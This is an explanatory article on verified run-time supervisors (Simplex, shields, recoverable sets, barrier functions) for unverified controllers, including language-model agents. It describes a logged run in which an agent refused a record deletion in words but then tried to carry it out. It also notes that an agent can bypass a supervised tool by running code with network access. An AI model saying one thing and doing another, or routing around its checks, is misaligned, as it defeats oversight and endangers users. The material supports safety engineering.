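# Verified supervisors for unverified learned policies: safe fallbacks, switching conditions and recoverability

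## Putting an unverified policy under a verified supervisor

A verified supervisor is a small program, checked thoroughly enough that engineers trust it, that sits between an untrusted decision-maker and the world. It examines each action before it takes effect and substitutes a safer one when safety is at risk. Aircraft engineers have used this arrangement for decades. AI researchers have adopted it because nobody knows how to verify large neural networks, the most capable automatic decision-makers.

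The untrusted part is a learned policy, a component that turns observations into actions and gets its behavior from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A neural network that steers a drone is a learned policy. So is a language-model agent, in which a language model receives a task and writes a call to a tool, for example to read a file, run code or send a message. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model then writes the next call, and so on until it signals that it has finished or reaches a limit. The agents tested in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) had at most ten turns and three tools, for reading files, writing files and running Python code. Commercial agents often have dozens of tools and run for hours.

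### Why nobody can verify the policy itself

To verify a program is to establish that it meets its stated requirements. For a sorting routine, the requirement fits in a sentence, and a programmer can prove loop by loop that the code meets it. Safety-critical software is much longer, but its designers keep it checkable by giving it explicit control flow, such as a finite list of modes and the permitted transitions between them. Yu and colleagues point out that a language-model agent has no such control flow. The model generates text piece by piece from a context that grows with every turn, and that text determines the agent's next step. The agent's progress through the task is only implicit in the same text.

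Proof methods also have trouble with the network's size and with specifying what to prove. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that both problems are severe when engineers apply formal verification directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that include language models. Nobody has formally stated what it would mean for an open-ended assistant to act correctly, so even with unlimited computing power there would be no theorem to prove.

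Testing is not a practical substitute for verification. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites this standard as part of the barrier to certifying autonomous control. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying, and if the software changes, the hours already flown may no longer be good evidence of its safety.

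A policy's own account of its intentions is also not much help. In one run that Yu and colleagues logged, the user asked an agent to delete a patient's record "just for fun". The agent refused in writing, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the database file several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. The study tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on only four tasks, so we can't infer from it how often current agents do this. But the run shows why a supervisor has to check what a policy does and can't rely on what it says.

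### The sorting example

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way to use such a component without verifying it. The principle is "using simplicity to control complexity", which his 2008 position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates with sorting.

Suppose a programmer has a very fast sorting program that is too intricate to verify, and a verified bubble sort that is simple but slow. They run in separate virtual machines so that a fault in the fast sort cannot damage the bubble sort. The fast sort can access the list only through a small verified object that lets it move items but not add, delete or alter them. When the fast sort stops, this object checks in one pass that the items are in order. A timer limits how long the fast sort can take, based on its expected speed. If the fast sort finishes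 in time and the list passes the check, the system outputs the result. Otherwise, the system uses the bubble sort.

The restriction on moves matters as much as the check. A list of zeros is in order, so a check for order alone would accept it as the answer to any sorting problem. Because the fast sort can only rearrange its input, any ordered list it produces must be the right one.

The scheme is attractive because checking an answer takes much less computation than producing one. For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while a bubble sort can take about 500 billion. The protection therefore adds almost no delay when the fast sort works. If the fast sort fails, the user has to wait for the timer and then for the bubble sort, but still gets a correct list. Sha stresses that the proof covers every possible sorting component, even a person sorting by hand, because it does not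 depend on how the fast sorter works. The guaranteed speed, however, depends entirely on the fallback, so improving it requires verifying a faster fallback.

### From checking outputs to checking states

Fault-tolerance engineers use the term "recovery block" for this kind of design, in which a program tests an output before using it. It works for sorting because a correct output is easy to recognize. In most control problems, it is harder to recognize. For example, no quick test can determine whether two degrees of left rudder is the correct command, because that may depend on the wind, the route and what the pilot wants to do in a minute's time.

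Sha proposes checking what state a command would leave the system in, rather than whether the command is correct. The supervisor rejects a command that might lead to instability. It allows even a poor command if the aircraft would stay within the stability margin of a simple, trusted fallback controller. In Sha's words, "we give it the benefit of doubt." A state is called recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. The safety proof in the next section depends on the system never leaving the set of recoverable states.

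The change from outputs to states also means the supervisor must act earlier. If a sort fails, only time is lost, because the bubble sort can still sort the same items. But once a rudder command has failed, the aircraft has already moved. The supervisor therefore has to predict at least one step ahead and intervene while the fallback can still succeed.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose flight software contains two controllers. Boeing developed the normal controller specifically for the 777, and it provides optimized control over a wide range of conditions but is very complex. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing originally wrote for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay inside the envelope where the secondary controller could stabilize it. The older control laws are trusted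 largely because they are simple and have a long service record, and "verified" in this literature often covers such evidence as well as mathematical proof.

### The parts of a supervisor

Every supervisor of this type has a monitor, a fallback and an intervention rule. The monitor tests whether a proposed action or the resulting state is acceptable. The fallback is the action or policy that takes over when the test fails. The intervention rule sets when the fallback takes over and, in systems that run continuously, when the learned policy can regain control. In the sorting system, the monitor is the order check and the timer, the fallback is the bubble sort, and the rule is to use the fast result only if it is on time and in order.

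Most designs are either Simplex architectures or shields. In the Simplex architecture, which Sha and others developed in the 1990s, an unverified controller runs the system until a verified decision rule switches control to a trusted baseline controller. A shield checks individual actions and permits only those after which the system can still be kept safe. Engineers usually compute the permitted set beforehand from a simplified model with discrete states. Terminology varies across the field, which Hobbs and colleagues call "run time assurance", listing the other names in a sidebar.

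None of this works if the supervisor itself can fail along with the policy. Sha gives three properties that engineers must verify, always relative to a fault model, meaning a stated list of the things that may go wrong:

- **Protection:** faults in the unverified component cannot corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two.
- **Timeliness:** the simple component runs within its timing constraints.
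- **Fault tolerance:** the simple component still functions correctly under every fault in the fault model.

The separate virtual machines protect the sorting system, and the timer keeps a fast sort that never finishes from delaying the bubble sort forever. Protection is much harder to establish when an agent can run arbitrary code on the same machine as its supervisor.

### A supervisor in service: the F-16

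The unverified component can also be a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The same problem arises in fighter aircraft, where events happen faster.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 over the Arizona desert at more than 400 knots and nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, watching from another jet, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System took over, rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force had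 begun installing the system on its F-16s less than two years earlier.

The design has the same three parts as the sorting system. Its monitor uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain database to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. The fallback is a single maneuver, which Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes as a roll to wings-level followed by a pull of five times gravity. The intervention rule is to start that maneuver at the last instant when it will still prevent a crash. The system responds the same way whatever the cause of the dive, whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or staring at a target, and a conscious pilot can override it.

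The supervisor deliberately waits until the last instant, because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and a system that kept seizing the controls would be useless to them. The US Navy has tested a similar system for its older F/A-18 Hornets, with fleet rollout due to begin in 2026. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports that one squadron devoted 16 flights over desert and mountains to making sure that the system did not trigger false warnings or recoveries. The Hornet system warns the pilot first, takes control only if the pilot fails to respond, and gives control back at a safe altitude.

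The F-16 system has a strong record. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure over 103 test flights, in a campaign that ended in 2010, and lists the May 2016 rescue as the fourth confirmed save in service. The highest official count, in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

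### Replacing the policy without redoing the proof

Simplex began as a way to upgrade industrial and military computers without shutting them down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that rejected a process improvement already proven on a pilot line. The required software change was simple, but the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify it had brought the whole process down.

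The standard protection of the time, running copies of the software on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not make upgrades easier. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the upgrade has no effect, however good it is. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the faulty copies win the vote. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. They resolved it by no longer requiring redundant controllers to agree. Two controllers may give quite different outputs as long as both satisfy the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurized cabin both keep passengers alive. A new controller can then run the plant while the old one stands ready. The scheme assumes that the plant's state is observable and controllable, which is reasonable for a chemical reactor but much less so for an agent working on the internet.

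Sha generalized the idea in the 2001 article that gave the principle its name. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Sha supervised, summarizes the result as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

The appeal for AI is much the same as it was for the factory. Developers replace their language models several times a year, and each new model behaves differently in ways that nobody can list in advance, so a safety argument about the model would have to start again each time. An argument about the supervisor would not need to be redone. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the supervisor gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. They also caution that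 a supervisor should increase confidence in a system whose primary controller already deserves some, rather than make up for a controller that doesn't. Even where the proof holds, a supervisor that constantly has to overrule its policy leaves the user with little more than the fallback.

Papers from 2026 apply the pattern to systems built on language models. Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex layer at the base of their design for vehicles, drones and robots that use foundation models, with a verified safe controller and either switching or shielding to enforce the limits. Their paper is a research agenda and covers only physical systems, for which earlier work already provides models of motion and controllers that can brake or land.

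Yu and colleagues go further and propose "Simplex-style Safety Interceptors" for agents that act on files and data. The interceptors are part of a layer that compares each action with the agent's declared intent, tracks the state of the run and can force the agent to stop. When the researchers later applied the layer to the logs of failed runs, it caught the violations they had observed and raised no false alarms on the harmless cases. This evidence is early, because only one of the four tasks was harmless and a replayed log cannot show what an agent would have tried after being blocked. Forced termination is also a far weaker fallback than the 747's control laws, which keep the aircraft flying. An agent stopped halfway through a job leaves files, accounts and messages in whatever condition its last permitted call produced.

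## Recoverable states and the safety proof

Stopping is a safe fallback for a robot vacuum cleaner, but it would crash an aircraft in flight. Whether a fallback protects a system depends on the system's state when the fallback takes over, so safety has to be proved in terms of states.

### Safe now and safe from now on

A state x holds all the information one needs to predict what the system will do next. For a car on a straight road with a wall across the end, two numbers are enough: the distance d to the wall and the speed v. The safety rules pick out the constraint set C, the states that break no rule at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues write each rule as a function φ that stays at zero or above as long as the rule holds:

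C = { x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i }

In one of their examples, two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 m apart, and φ is the separation minus 30 m. For the car, the only rule is d ≥ 0.

A state in C can still be unrecoverable. Suppose the car is travelling at v = 20 m/s and its brakes can slow it by at most b = 5 m/s every second. It needs v/b = 4 seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed while braking, so it travels v²/(2b) = 40 m. If the car is 30 m from the wall, it is still in C but can no longer stop in time. Even if it brakes fully from that moment, it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

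The supervisor therefore needs a smaller set than C. Let B(t, x) be the state that the system reaches if the fallback runs from x for a time t. The recoverable set R contains the states from which the fallback never breaks a rule:

R = { x : B(t, x) is in C for every t ≥ 0 }

R depends on the fallback. If the fallback brakes at the full 5 m/s², the car is recoverable whenever d ≥ v²/10. If the fallback brakes at 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so R is smaller.

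The viability kernel K does not depend on the fallback. It contains every state from which at least one policy could keep the system safe:

K = { x : some policy keeps the system in C at every t ≥ 0, starting from x }

Every recoverable state is in the kernel, and every state in the kernel is in C. Nothing can stop this car faster than full braking, so the strong fallback recovers the whole kernel. With the gentle fallback, a car doing 20 m/s at 60 m from the wall is in K but outside R, because full braking could still stop it before the wall but the gentle fallback could not. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) applies the kernel to autonomous AI agents and adds an exit time, the time until a given course of behavior first leaves the constraint set. From any state in the kernel, at least one course has an infinite exit time. It is much harder to say what an agent's state consists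 of than to carry the definition over to agents.

### The proof

Write f(x, u) for the state one step after the system takes action u in state x. The proof needs two facts about R, and both follow from its definition:

- Every state in R is also in C, because the fallback's run from x begins at x itself.
- One step of the fallback from a state in R leads to another state in R. If the fallback stays within the rules forever from x, it also does so from every later state on the same run.

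When the learned policy proposes an action u, the supervisor computes the next state f(x, u). If that state is in R, the supervisor passes the action. Otherwise, it runs the fallback for one step.

Suppose the system starts in R. If the supervisor passes the first action, the next state is in R, because that is what the supervisor checked. If it rejects the action, the next state is in R by the second fact. Either way the system is still in R, and the same argument applies to every later step. So the system never leaves R, and by the first fact it never breaks a rule.

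To apply the argument to the car, suppose the supervisor checks once a second, the fallback is full braking, and the learned policy always proposes holding the current speed.

| Time | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance left after a second at this speed | Distance needed to stop | Supervisor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80 m | 20 m/s | 60 m | 40 m | pass |
| 1 s | 60 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 40 m | pass |
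| 2 s | 40 m | 20 m/s | 20 m | 40 m | brake |
| 3 s | 22.5 m | 15 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m | brake |
| 4 s | 10 m | 10 m/s | 0 m | 10 m | brake |
| 5 s | 2.5 m | 5 m/s | −2.5 m | 2.5 m | brake |

The car stops at six seconds, just touching the wall, so real designs add a margin. A supervisor that checked only the constraint set would have approved the proposal at two seconds, because being 20 m from the wall violates no constraint. By the time it detected an upcoming violation, braking could not have prevented it.

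*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives this proof for a supervisor that tests for recoverability by simulation. A computer can't simulate the fallback forever, so the supervisor checks whether the fallback safely reaches a resting condition within a fixed number of steps. A walking robot, for example, has to come to a stop standing upright, and a separate simple controller can then hold it there indefinitely. If the simulation reaches the step limit first, the supervisor treats the state as unrecoverable, which may cause a needless intervention but doesn't invalidate the proof.

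The proof, like Sha's argument about sorting, does not depend on where a proposed action came from, so it holds even for a hostile policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls such a proof "policy-agnostic" for this reason.

In Bastani's experiment, a neural network had to drive a simulated cart to the right while keeping a pole on top of it within 0.15 radians (about nine degrees) of upright. The network had trained on 200-step runs and was perfectly safe over that length without a supervisor. In 1,000-step runs, the share of time the pole spent within the limit fell to almost nothing without the supervisor but stayed at 100 percent with it. The supervisor's model of the cart was the simulator itself, so the experiment confirms the logic of the proof but provides little evidence of how well its assumptions hold elsewhere.

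The guarantee also covers only the rules written into C. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) describes flights of a small drone whose task required more than avoiding unsafe states. A supervisor that enforced only safety kept the drone safe, but the drone still violated its task specification. A robot that never moves also satisfies the theorem, although *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) notes that some customers may return such a robot.

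### Putting a number on safety

Membership of R or K is a yes-or-no matter. Control engineers often compute a number instead, which also tells them how close the call is. They begin with a margin function ℓ(x) that is negative exactly when the state breaks a rule. For the car, ℓ is the distance to the wall, and it becomes negative if the model lets the car pass through. The value of a state is the best achievable worst margin:

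V(x) = the maximum, over all policies, of the minimum of ℓ over all future times

The viability kernel is then the set of states where V(x) ≥ 0. For the car moving toward the wall, V = d − v²/2b. At 60 m and 20 m/s, V is 20 m, the gap that would remain if the car braked at once. At 30 m and the same speed, V is −10 m, so the car would need another 10 m to stop even if it braked at once.

Taking the minimum makes this a measure of safety, because good performance at other times can't make up for a crash. Reinforcement learning ordinarily sums rewards and costs over time, so a thousand pleasant miles of driving can outweigh one crash. As So and colleagues note, the best course of action by that measure may incur a large cost if it also earns a large reward.

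Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the equation that V satisfies when time moves in steps:

V(x) = min { ℓ(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The worst margin from here on is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin after the best next action. At 60 m and 20 m/s, the current margin is 60 m. After a second of braking, the car is 42.5 m away at 15 m/s and needs 22.5 m to stop, so its value is 20 m. The smaller of 60 and 20 is 20, as before.

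A supervisor with access to V passes an action if V(f(x, u)) ≥ 0 and otherwise takes the action that maximizes V(f(x, u)). It is the least restrictive supervisor because it blocks only actions that would take the system out of the kernel. For systems with few state variables, a computer can approximate V on a grid. Wang and colleagues do this for a car on a race track, with five variables for position, heading, speed and turning rate. The safe region shrinks away from the edges of the track as the car goes faster. Grids soon become unmanageable as variables are added, so engineers use other approximations for larger systems, including learned ones.

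Most supervisors therefore use the smallest margin reached while running one specific fallback. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a supervisor may overrule a policy that would have stayed safe on its own, because it judges an action by whether the fallback could keep the system safe afterward. If the learned policy was about to turn off the road 35 m before the wall, a supervisor that can only brake will still step in at 40 m.

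### Why any fallback will do

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends the proof to AI systems that interact with people. In one example, a chatbot helps a child prepare food. Telling the child to take a bowl does no immediate harm, but a few turns later the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. The chatbot should have told the child to take a microwave-safe bowl at the start, for the same reason that the car should have braked at 40 m.

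In their version, the state is the AI's internal representation of the conversation and the world, and the supervisor must allow for anything the person might plausibly do. Under their theorem, the system never enters a state that the AI would recognize as a failure, whatever its ordinary policy proposes, provided that the monitor classifies the starting state as safe under the fallback and the person's behavior stays within the range the supervisor allows for.

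The theorem holds for any fallback, provided that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will succeed. The induction proof doesn't require a good fallback, because R is defined as the set of states from which the fallback works. A poor fallback has a small R, so the supervisor must restrict the system more to keep it inside R. For example, a car with gentle brakes must start slowing 80 m from the wall instead of 40 m, but it still doesn't crash.

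Bastani's cart shows how much a limited fallback can restrict movement. In one version, Bastani removed the part of the fallback that brings a moving cart to rest and kept only the part that balances the pole once the cart is nearly still. The pole stayed up 100 percent of the time, but the cart hardly went anywhere because the supervisor could never let it leave the region where balancing alone was enough.

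If the fallback is too weak, the system may start outside R, where the theorem does not guarantee safety. The car with gentle brakes is outside R at 60 m. If the fallback works from no state at all, R is empty and the theorem is only vacuously true. For a chatbot, the harder condition to meet is correct prediction, because the monitor would need a reliable model of the person to forecast whether an apology or a change of subject would prevent harm. Bajcsy and Fisac propose learning the monitor and the fallback from simulated interactions, and they expect this to provide statistical assurances rather than hard guarantees for the foreseeable future.

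### The six premises

Hsu and colleagues explain that a safety proof sets out conditions under which a system will not suffer a specified kind of failure. They are answering the objection that such proofs are meant to guarantee absolute safety, which nobody can deliver. The supervisor's proof has six conditions, and each can fail while the other five hold.

1. A recoverable start. The system must be in R when the supervisor begins work. An engineer who switches the supervisor on when the car is 30 m from the wall gets no protection from it.
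2. An accurate model. The predicted next state must match the real one, or differ by no more than the supervisor allows for. On a wet road where the brakes manage only 2.5 m/s², a car that the supervisor calls recoverable at 40 m hits the wall at about 14 m/s.
3. A fallback that works from every state called recoverable. It has to do in service what the supervisor expects of it. A supervisor may let an agent edit a database because it can always restore last night's backup, when the backup job has been failing for a month.
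4. A monitor that sees what it needs. The supervisor must know the current state well enough to judge it. Bajcsy and Fisac point out that a chatbot may not readily detect the psychological effect of a racist remark on the user who reads it.
5. Checks and takeover in time. The supervisor must finish its check and the fallback must take effect before the system leaves R. At 20 m/s, a half-second delay uses up 10 m, so a supervisor that orders the brakes on at 40 m is already too late.
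6. No path round the supervisor. Every action that can affect safety must pass through the check. If the supervisor inspects an agent's email tool but the agent can also run code with network access, the agent can send the same message unchecked.

The first premise is the base case of the induction. The second and fourth make the check on a proposed action correct, and the third makes the fallback's step safe. The last two ensure that the system runs the same loop that the proof describes.

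Engineers can control some of these premises by restricting where a system operates, for example by confining a vehicle to mapped roads in good weather. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, explain why this works poorly in what they call open environments, where the possible situations are too many or too rare to list in advance. Safety standards for automated vehicles therefore also require the system to detect when it is approaching the edge of its intended conditions and to begin a controlled fallback, which helps only if the fallback still works in those conditions.

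The first premise is easy to overlook because most demonstrations start in a safe state. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, observe that recent supervisors for language-model agents also assume a safe start, and they tested what happens without one. They gave a language model a simulated power grid with overloaded lines and asked it to fix them. A supervisor first tried each proposed action on a copy of the simulator. When it accepted only actions that left no line overloaded, the grid recovered in 0 of 21 episodes. This was inevitable, because the researchers had chosen cases that needed several actions, so no single action could pass, but it shows how a strict supervisor can keep a system in the condition it is supposed to prevent.

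They fixed this by accepting an action if it overloaded no new line and made no overloaded line more than slightly worse. All 21 episodes then recovered. The new test in effect enforces a weaker rule, that the set of overloaded lines must never grow. The grid was already breaking the original rule, but it satisfied this one at the start. The induction therefore works again for the weaker rule, as long as the simulator matches the grid and the model can act only through the supervised tools.

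### Irreversible steps and unrecoverable states

A supervisor doesn't have to stop every irreversible action. An action is irreversible if nobody with the available authority and saved information can restore or make good what it changed. The state that follows is unrecoverable only if the fallback can no longer prevent a broken rule.

When an agent pays the right supplier the right amount on the right day, it usually can't undo the payment, but the payment does no harm and leaves the state as safe as before. Hobbs and colleagues give the physical example of a spacecraft that must stay a minimum distance from another without running out of fuel. Every thruster burn is irreversible because the fuel level only goes down, but the spacecraft remains recoverable as long as it can reach an orbit that maintains the minimum distance with the engines off. Each burn leaves less fuel for later maneuvers,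 so a long series of irreversible steps, each harmless on its own, can end in a state from which the system can't handle the next emergency.

The opposite case, a reversible action that leads to an unrecoverable state, is more dangerous because it looks harmless. Suppose an agent types a wrong account number into a payroll file one minute before the bank collects it, and any correction needs an approval that takes ten minutes. Retyping the old number would undo the edit completely, but nobody can get approval in time, so a salary will go to the wrong account. Similarly, the driver 30 m from the wall can still slow down but no longer has room to stop.

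Being able to undo an action therefore protects the system only if the system breaks no rule before the undo finishes. If that condition holds and the earlier state was in the viability kernel, the present state must be in the kernel too, since the system can stay safe by returning. Whether the present state is also in the recoverable set depends on whether the fallback includes that undo.

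## Switching conditions: when the supervisor takes over

An artificial pancreas measures the blood sugar of a person with type 1 diabetes and pumps in insulin automatically. If it delivers too much, it can turn the pump off, but the insulin already in the body keeps lowering blood sugar. A supervisor that waited until blood sugar was too low would therefore always be too late. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) put a supervisor around a neural network that controlled such a pump in simulation. The supervisor turned the pump off as soon as the network proposed a dose that could take blood sugar below the safe range even if no more insulin followed.

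The supervisor takes control when the forward switching condition is met and gives it back when the reverse switching condition is met. The safety proof in the previous section used the simplest forward condition: predict the next state and take over if that state isn't recoverable. But a real supervisor checks the system only at intervals and can't correct anything that happens between checks, so it has to allow for what could happen before the next check.

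### One decision period ahead

The car in the earlier example travels at 20 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 40 m to stop. Suppose the supervisor checks every 0.5 seconds, and the learned policy can accelerate at up to 3 m/s². If the supervisor doesn't know what the policy will do before the next check, it has to allow for full acceleration:

- In half a second the car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 m.
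- Its speed rises to 21.5 m/s, and from that speed it needs 21.5² / (2 × 5) = 46.2 m to stop.

The supervisor must therefore overrule the policy at 10.4 + 46.2 = 56.6 m from the wall, not at 40 m. For a decision period τ and a maximum acceleration a, it may leave the policy in control only if

d ≥ vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b)

The decision period strongly affects when the supervisor must take over. The supervisor can wait until 43.2 m if it checks every 0.1 seconds, but has to step in at 74.4 m if it checks every second. Seeing the proposed action in advance also helps. If the supervisor knows that the policy will hold its speed for the next half second, it needs 50 m (10 m of travel plus 40 m of braking).

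Damare, Roy and colleagues' *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* gives the general condition: the supervisor must take over if the proposed action could bring the system into an unsafe state at any time during the period, or leave it in an unrecoverable state at the end. Checking only the end isn't enough, because a car that hits a cyclist early in the period may be in a recoverable state half a second later.

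Phan and colleagues list three ways to run this test. Engineers can shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change in one period and have the supervisor take over whenever the system is outside the smaller set; this method gave the 56.6 m. If the model gives a single outcome for each action, the supervisor can simulate the proposed action for one period, which gives 50 m for a car holding its speed. If the outcome is uncertain, the supervisor must compute every state the action might lead to and check that all are recoverable.

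### Computing the recoverable region

The car's recoverable set has a formula, but for most systems engineers have to compute the set. A common method, reachability analysis, starts from a set of states and computes, step by step, sets that are certain to contain every state the fallback could lead to. If the new sets eventually fall inside the ones already computed, the fallback can't take the system outside them. If those sets also contain no violations, every state in them is recoverable.

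The computed sets are usually somewhat too large, because the exact shapes are too hard to calculate, and the errors build up over time. These errors are on the safe side, but they can make it impossible to prove that a recoverable state is recoverable, and the supervisor then takes over unnecessarily.

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, reduce these needless takeovers by extending the region while the system runs. When the unverified controller proposes an action that would leave the known region, the supervisor analyzes what the fallback would do from the states just outside it. If the fallback is safe there, the supervisor adds those states to the region and allows the action. In tests with a simulated race car on the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits, computing the initial region took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer,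 and each switching test then took about 10 milliseconds. Most of the new proofs were needed in the first lap, and later laps needed about 40 each.

Each proof took up to a second, which is a long time at racing speed. A supervisor with a slower computer can use the fallback in the meantime and extend the region later. The researchers also tried proving safety for larger groups of neighboring states at once. Over seven and a half laps, quadrupling the group size cut the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803 but raised the number of takeovers from 123 to 268, because proofs for larger groups failed more often.

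A supervisor can also simulate the fallback at each check, as the F-16 system does. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works better in a changing environment, because engineers only have to update the simulation. But a long simulation is more sensitive to noise. Many designs, including Bastani's, therefore combine the two methods, so the simulation only has to reach a small safe region that engineers found in advance.

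### Barrier functions

Like the value V in the previous section, a barrier function h gives the supervisor a number to check. It is negative in every unsafe state, and when the fallback is in control it satisfies

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly while it is large, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. If the fallback takes over while h is positive, the system never becomes unsafe.

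For the car, V itself works as a barrier function, so h = d − v²/2b, which stays constant under full braking. If the car is doing 20 m/s and accelerating at 3 m/s², h falls at 32 m/s. At 56.6 m from the wall, h is 16.6 m, and half a second at that rate would leave 0.6 m. But h falls slightly faster as the car speeds up, which can use up the remaining 0.6 m within the period, so the supervisor has to take over, as the first calculation found.

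Damare and colleagues automate this calculation. Their supervisor predicts h one period ahead with a polynomial, subtracts the largest possible prediction error, and takes over if the result is zero or less. The error bound holds only within normal operating limits, so the supervisor also takes over if any variable is close enough to its limit to cross it within the period. To set that margin, engineers need to know how much each variable can change in one period. The supervisor then only has to evaluate a polynomial, which takes far less computation than reachability analysis.

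The researchers tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. A neural network controlled the voltage from the solar panels, which had to stay within 3 percent of 480 volts, and the supervisor checked it every 3.2 milliseconds. To see whether the condition was too cautious, the researchers replaced the network with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, the supervisor took over after 127.4 steps on average. Without the supervisor, the voltage exceeded the limit after 130.2 steps on average, so the supervisor took over about nine milliseconds before the violation.

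The network was well trained and never triggered a takeover in ordinary runs. The researchers then searched from 100,000 starting states for small changes to the network's input that would make it fail, and found five. In each case, the network broke the voltage limit when it ran alone, and the supervisor prevented the violation when it was active.

### Storing a backup plan

The designs so far need a fallback that engineers have verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement. Their supervisor always holds a complete backup plan that it has already checked, and at each step it tries to replace that plan with a newer one:

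1. The learned policy proposes a command.
2. An unverified planner builds a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere the system can safely remain.
3. The supervisor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe from start to finish and forever after, it becomes the stored plan. Otherwise, the supervisor keeps the old one.
4. The supervisor carries out the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list. If only one command is left, the supervisor keeps repeating it.

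If the new plan passes the supervisor's check, its first command is the one the learned policy proposed, so the policy stays in control. If the planner fails, crashes or takes too long, the supervisor follows the old plan, which is still safe from the current state. The system must start with a safe plan, and the check must be correct, but neither the policy nor the planner has to be reliable.

A supervisor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result about when the policy keeps control. The system carries out the policy's commands at every step if every command the policy proposes is recoverable, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the supervisor accepts every safe plan.

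In the largest test, 15 simulated F-16s started evenly spaced around a circle 90,000 feet across, and each flew straight toward the opposite side. The planner used neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered encounters between only two aircraft. When the networks flew the F-16s without the supervisor, two aircraft collided. The supervisor's initial backup plan was for every aircraft to fly in clockwise circles indefinitely. With the supervisor, the closest pair stayed 1,500.5 feet apart, against a required 1,500, and the aircraft moved around the center as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

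The design also interfered less. In a test with four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the original networks kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart and pushed them far off course. The supervised version let them come within 1,600 feet of each other.

Half a foot of clearance is enough only when the model is exact, as it was here. Computing time is another constraint. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, and the supervisor made a decision every two seconds. If a similar computer simulated all 15 aircraft one after another, it could look only about seven seconds ahead between decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. The aircraft would stay safe if the supervisor ran out of time, but they would spend much of the flight following old backup plans. The check is quick for simpler systems. The supervisor needed about two milliseconds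 for seven robots moving in two dimensions, even allowing for random disturbances.

### Changing the action instead of switching

Switching replaces the policy's action completely, even if a small correction would have been enough. A minimal-change filter looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Hobbs and colleagues give the standard form, in which u is the action the system takes and u_des is the one the policy wanted:

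minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The constraint has the same form as the barrier condition above, with α in place of σ, but it applies to every action the system takes. The filter needs no fallback as long as some available action always satisfies the constraint.

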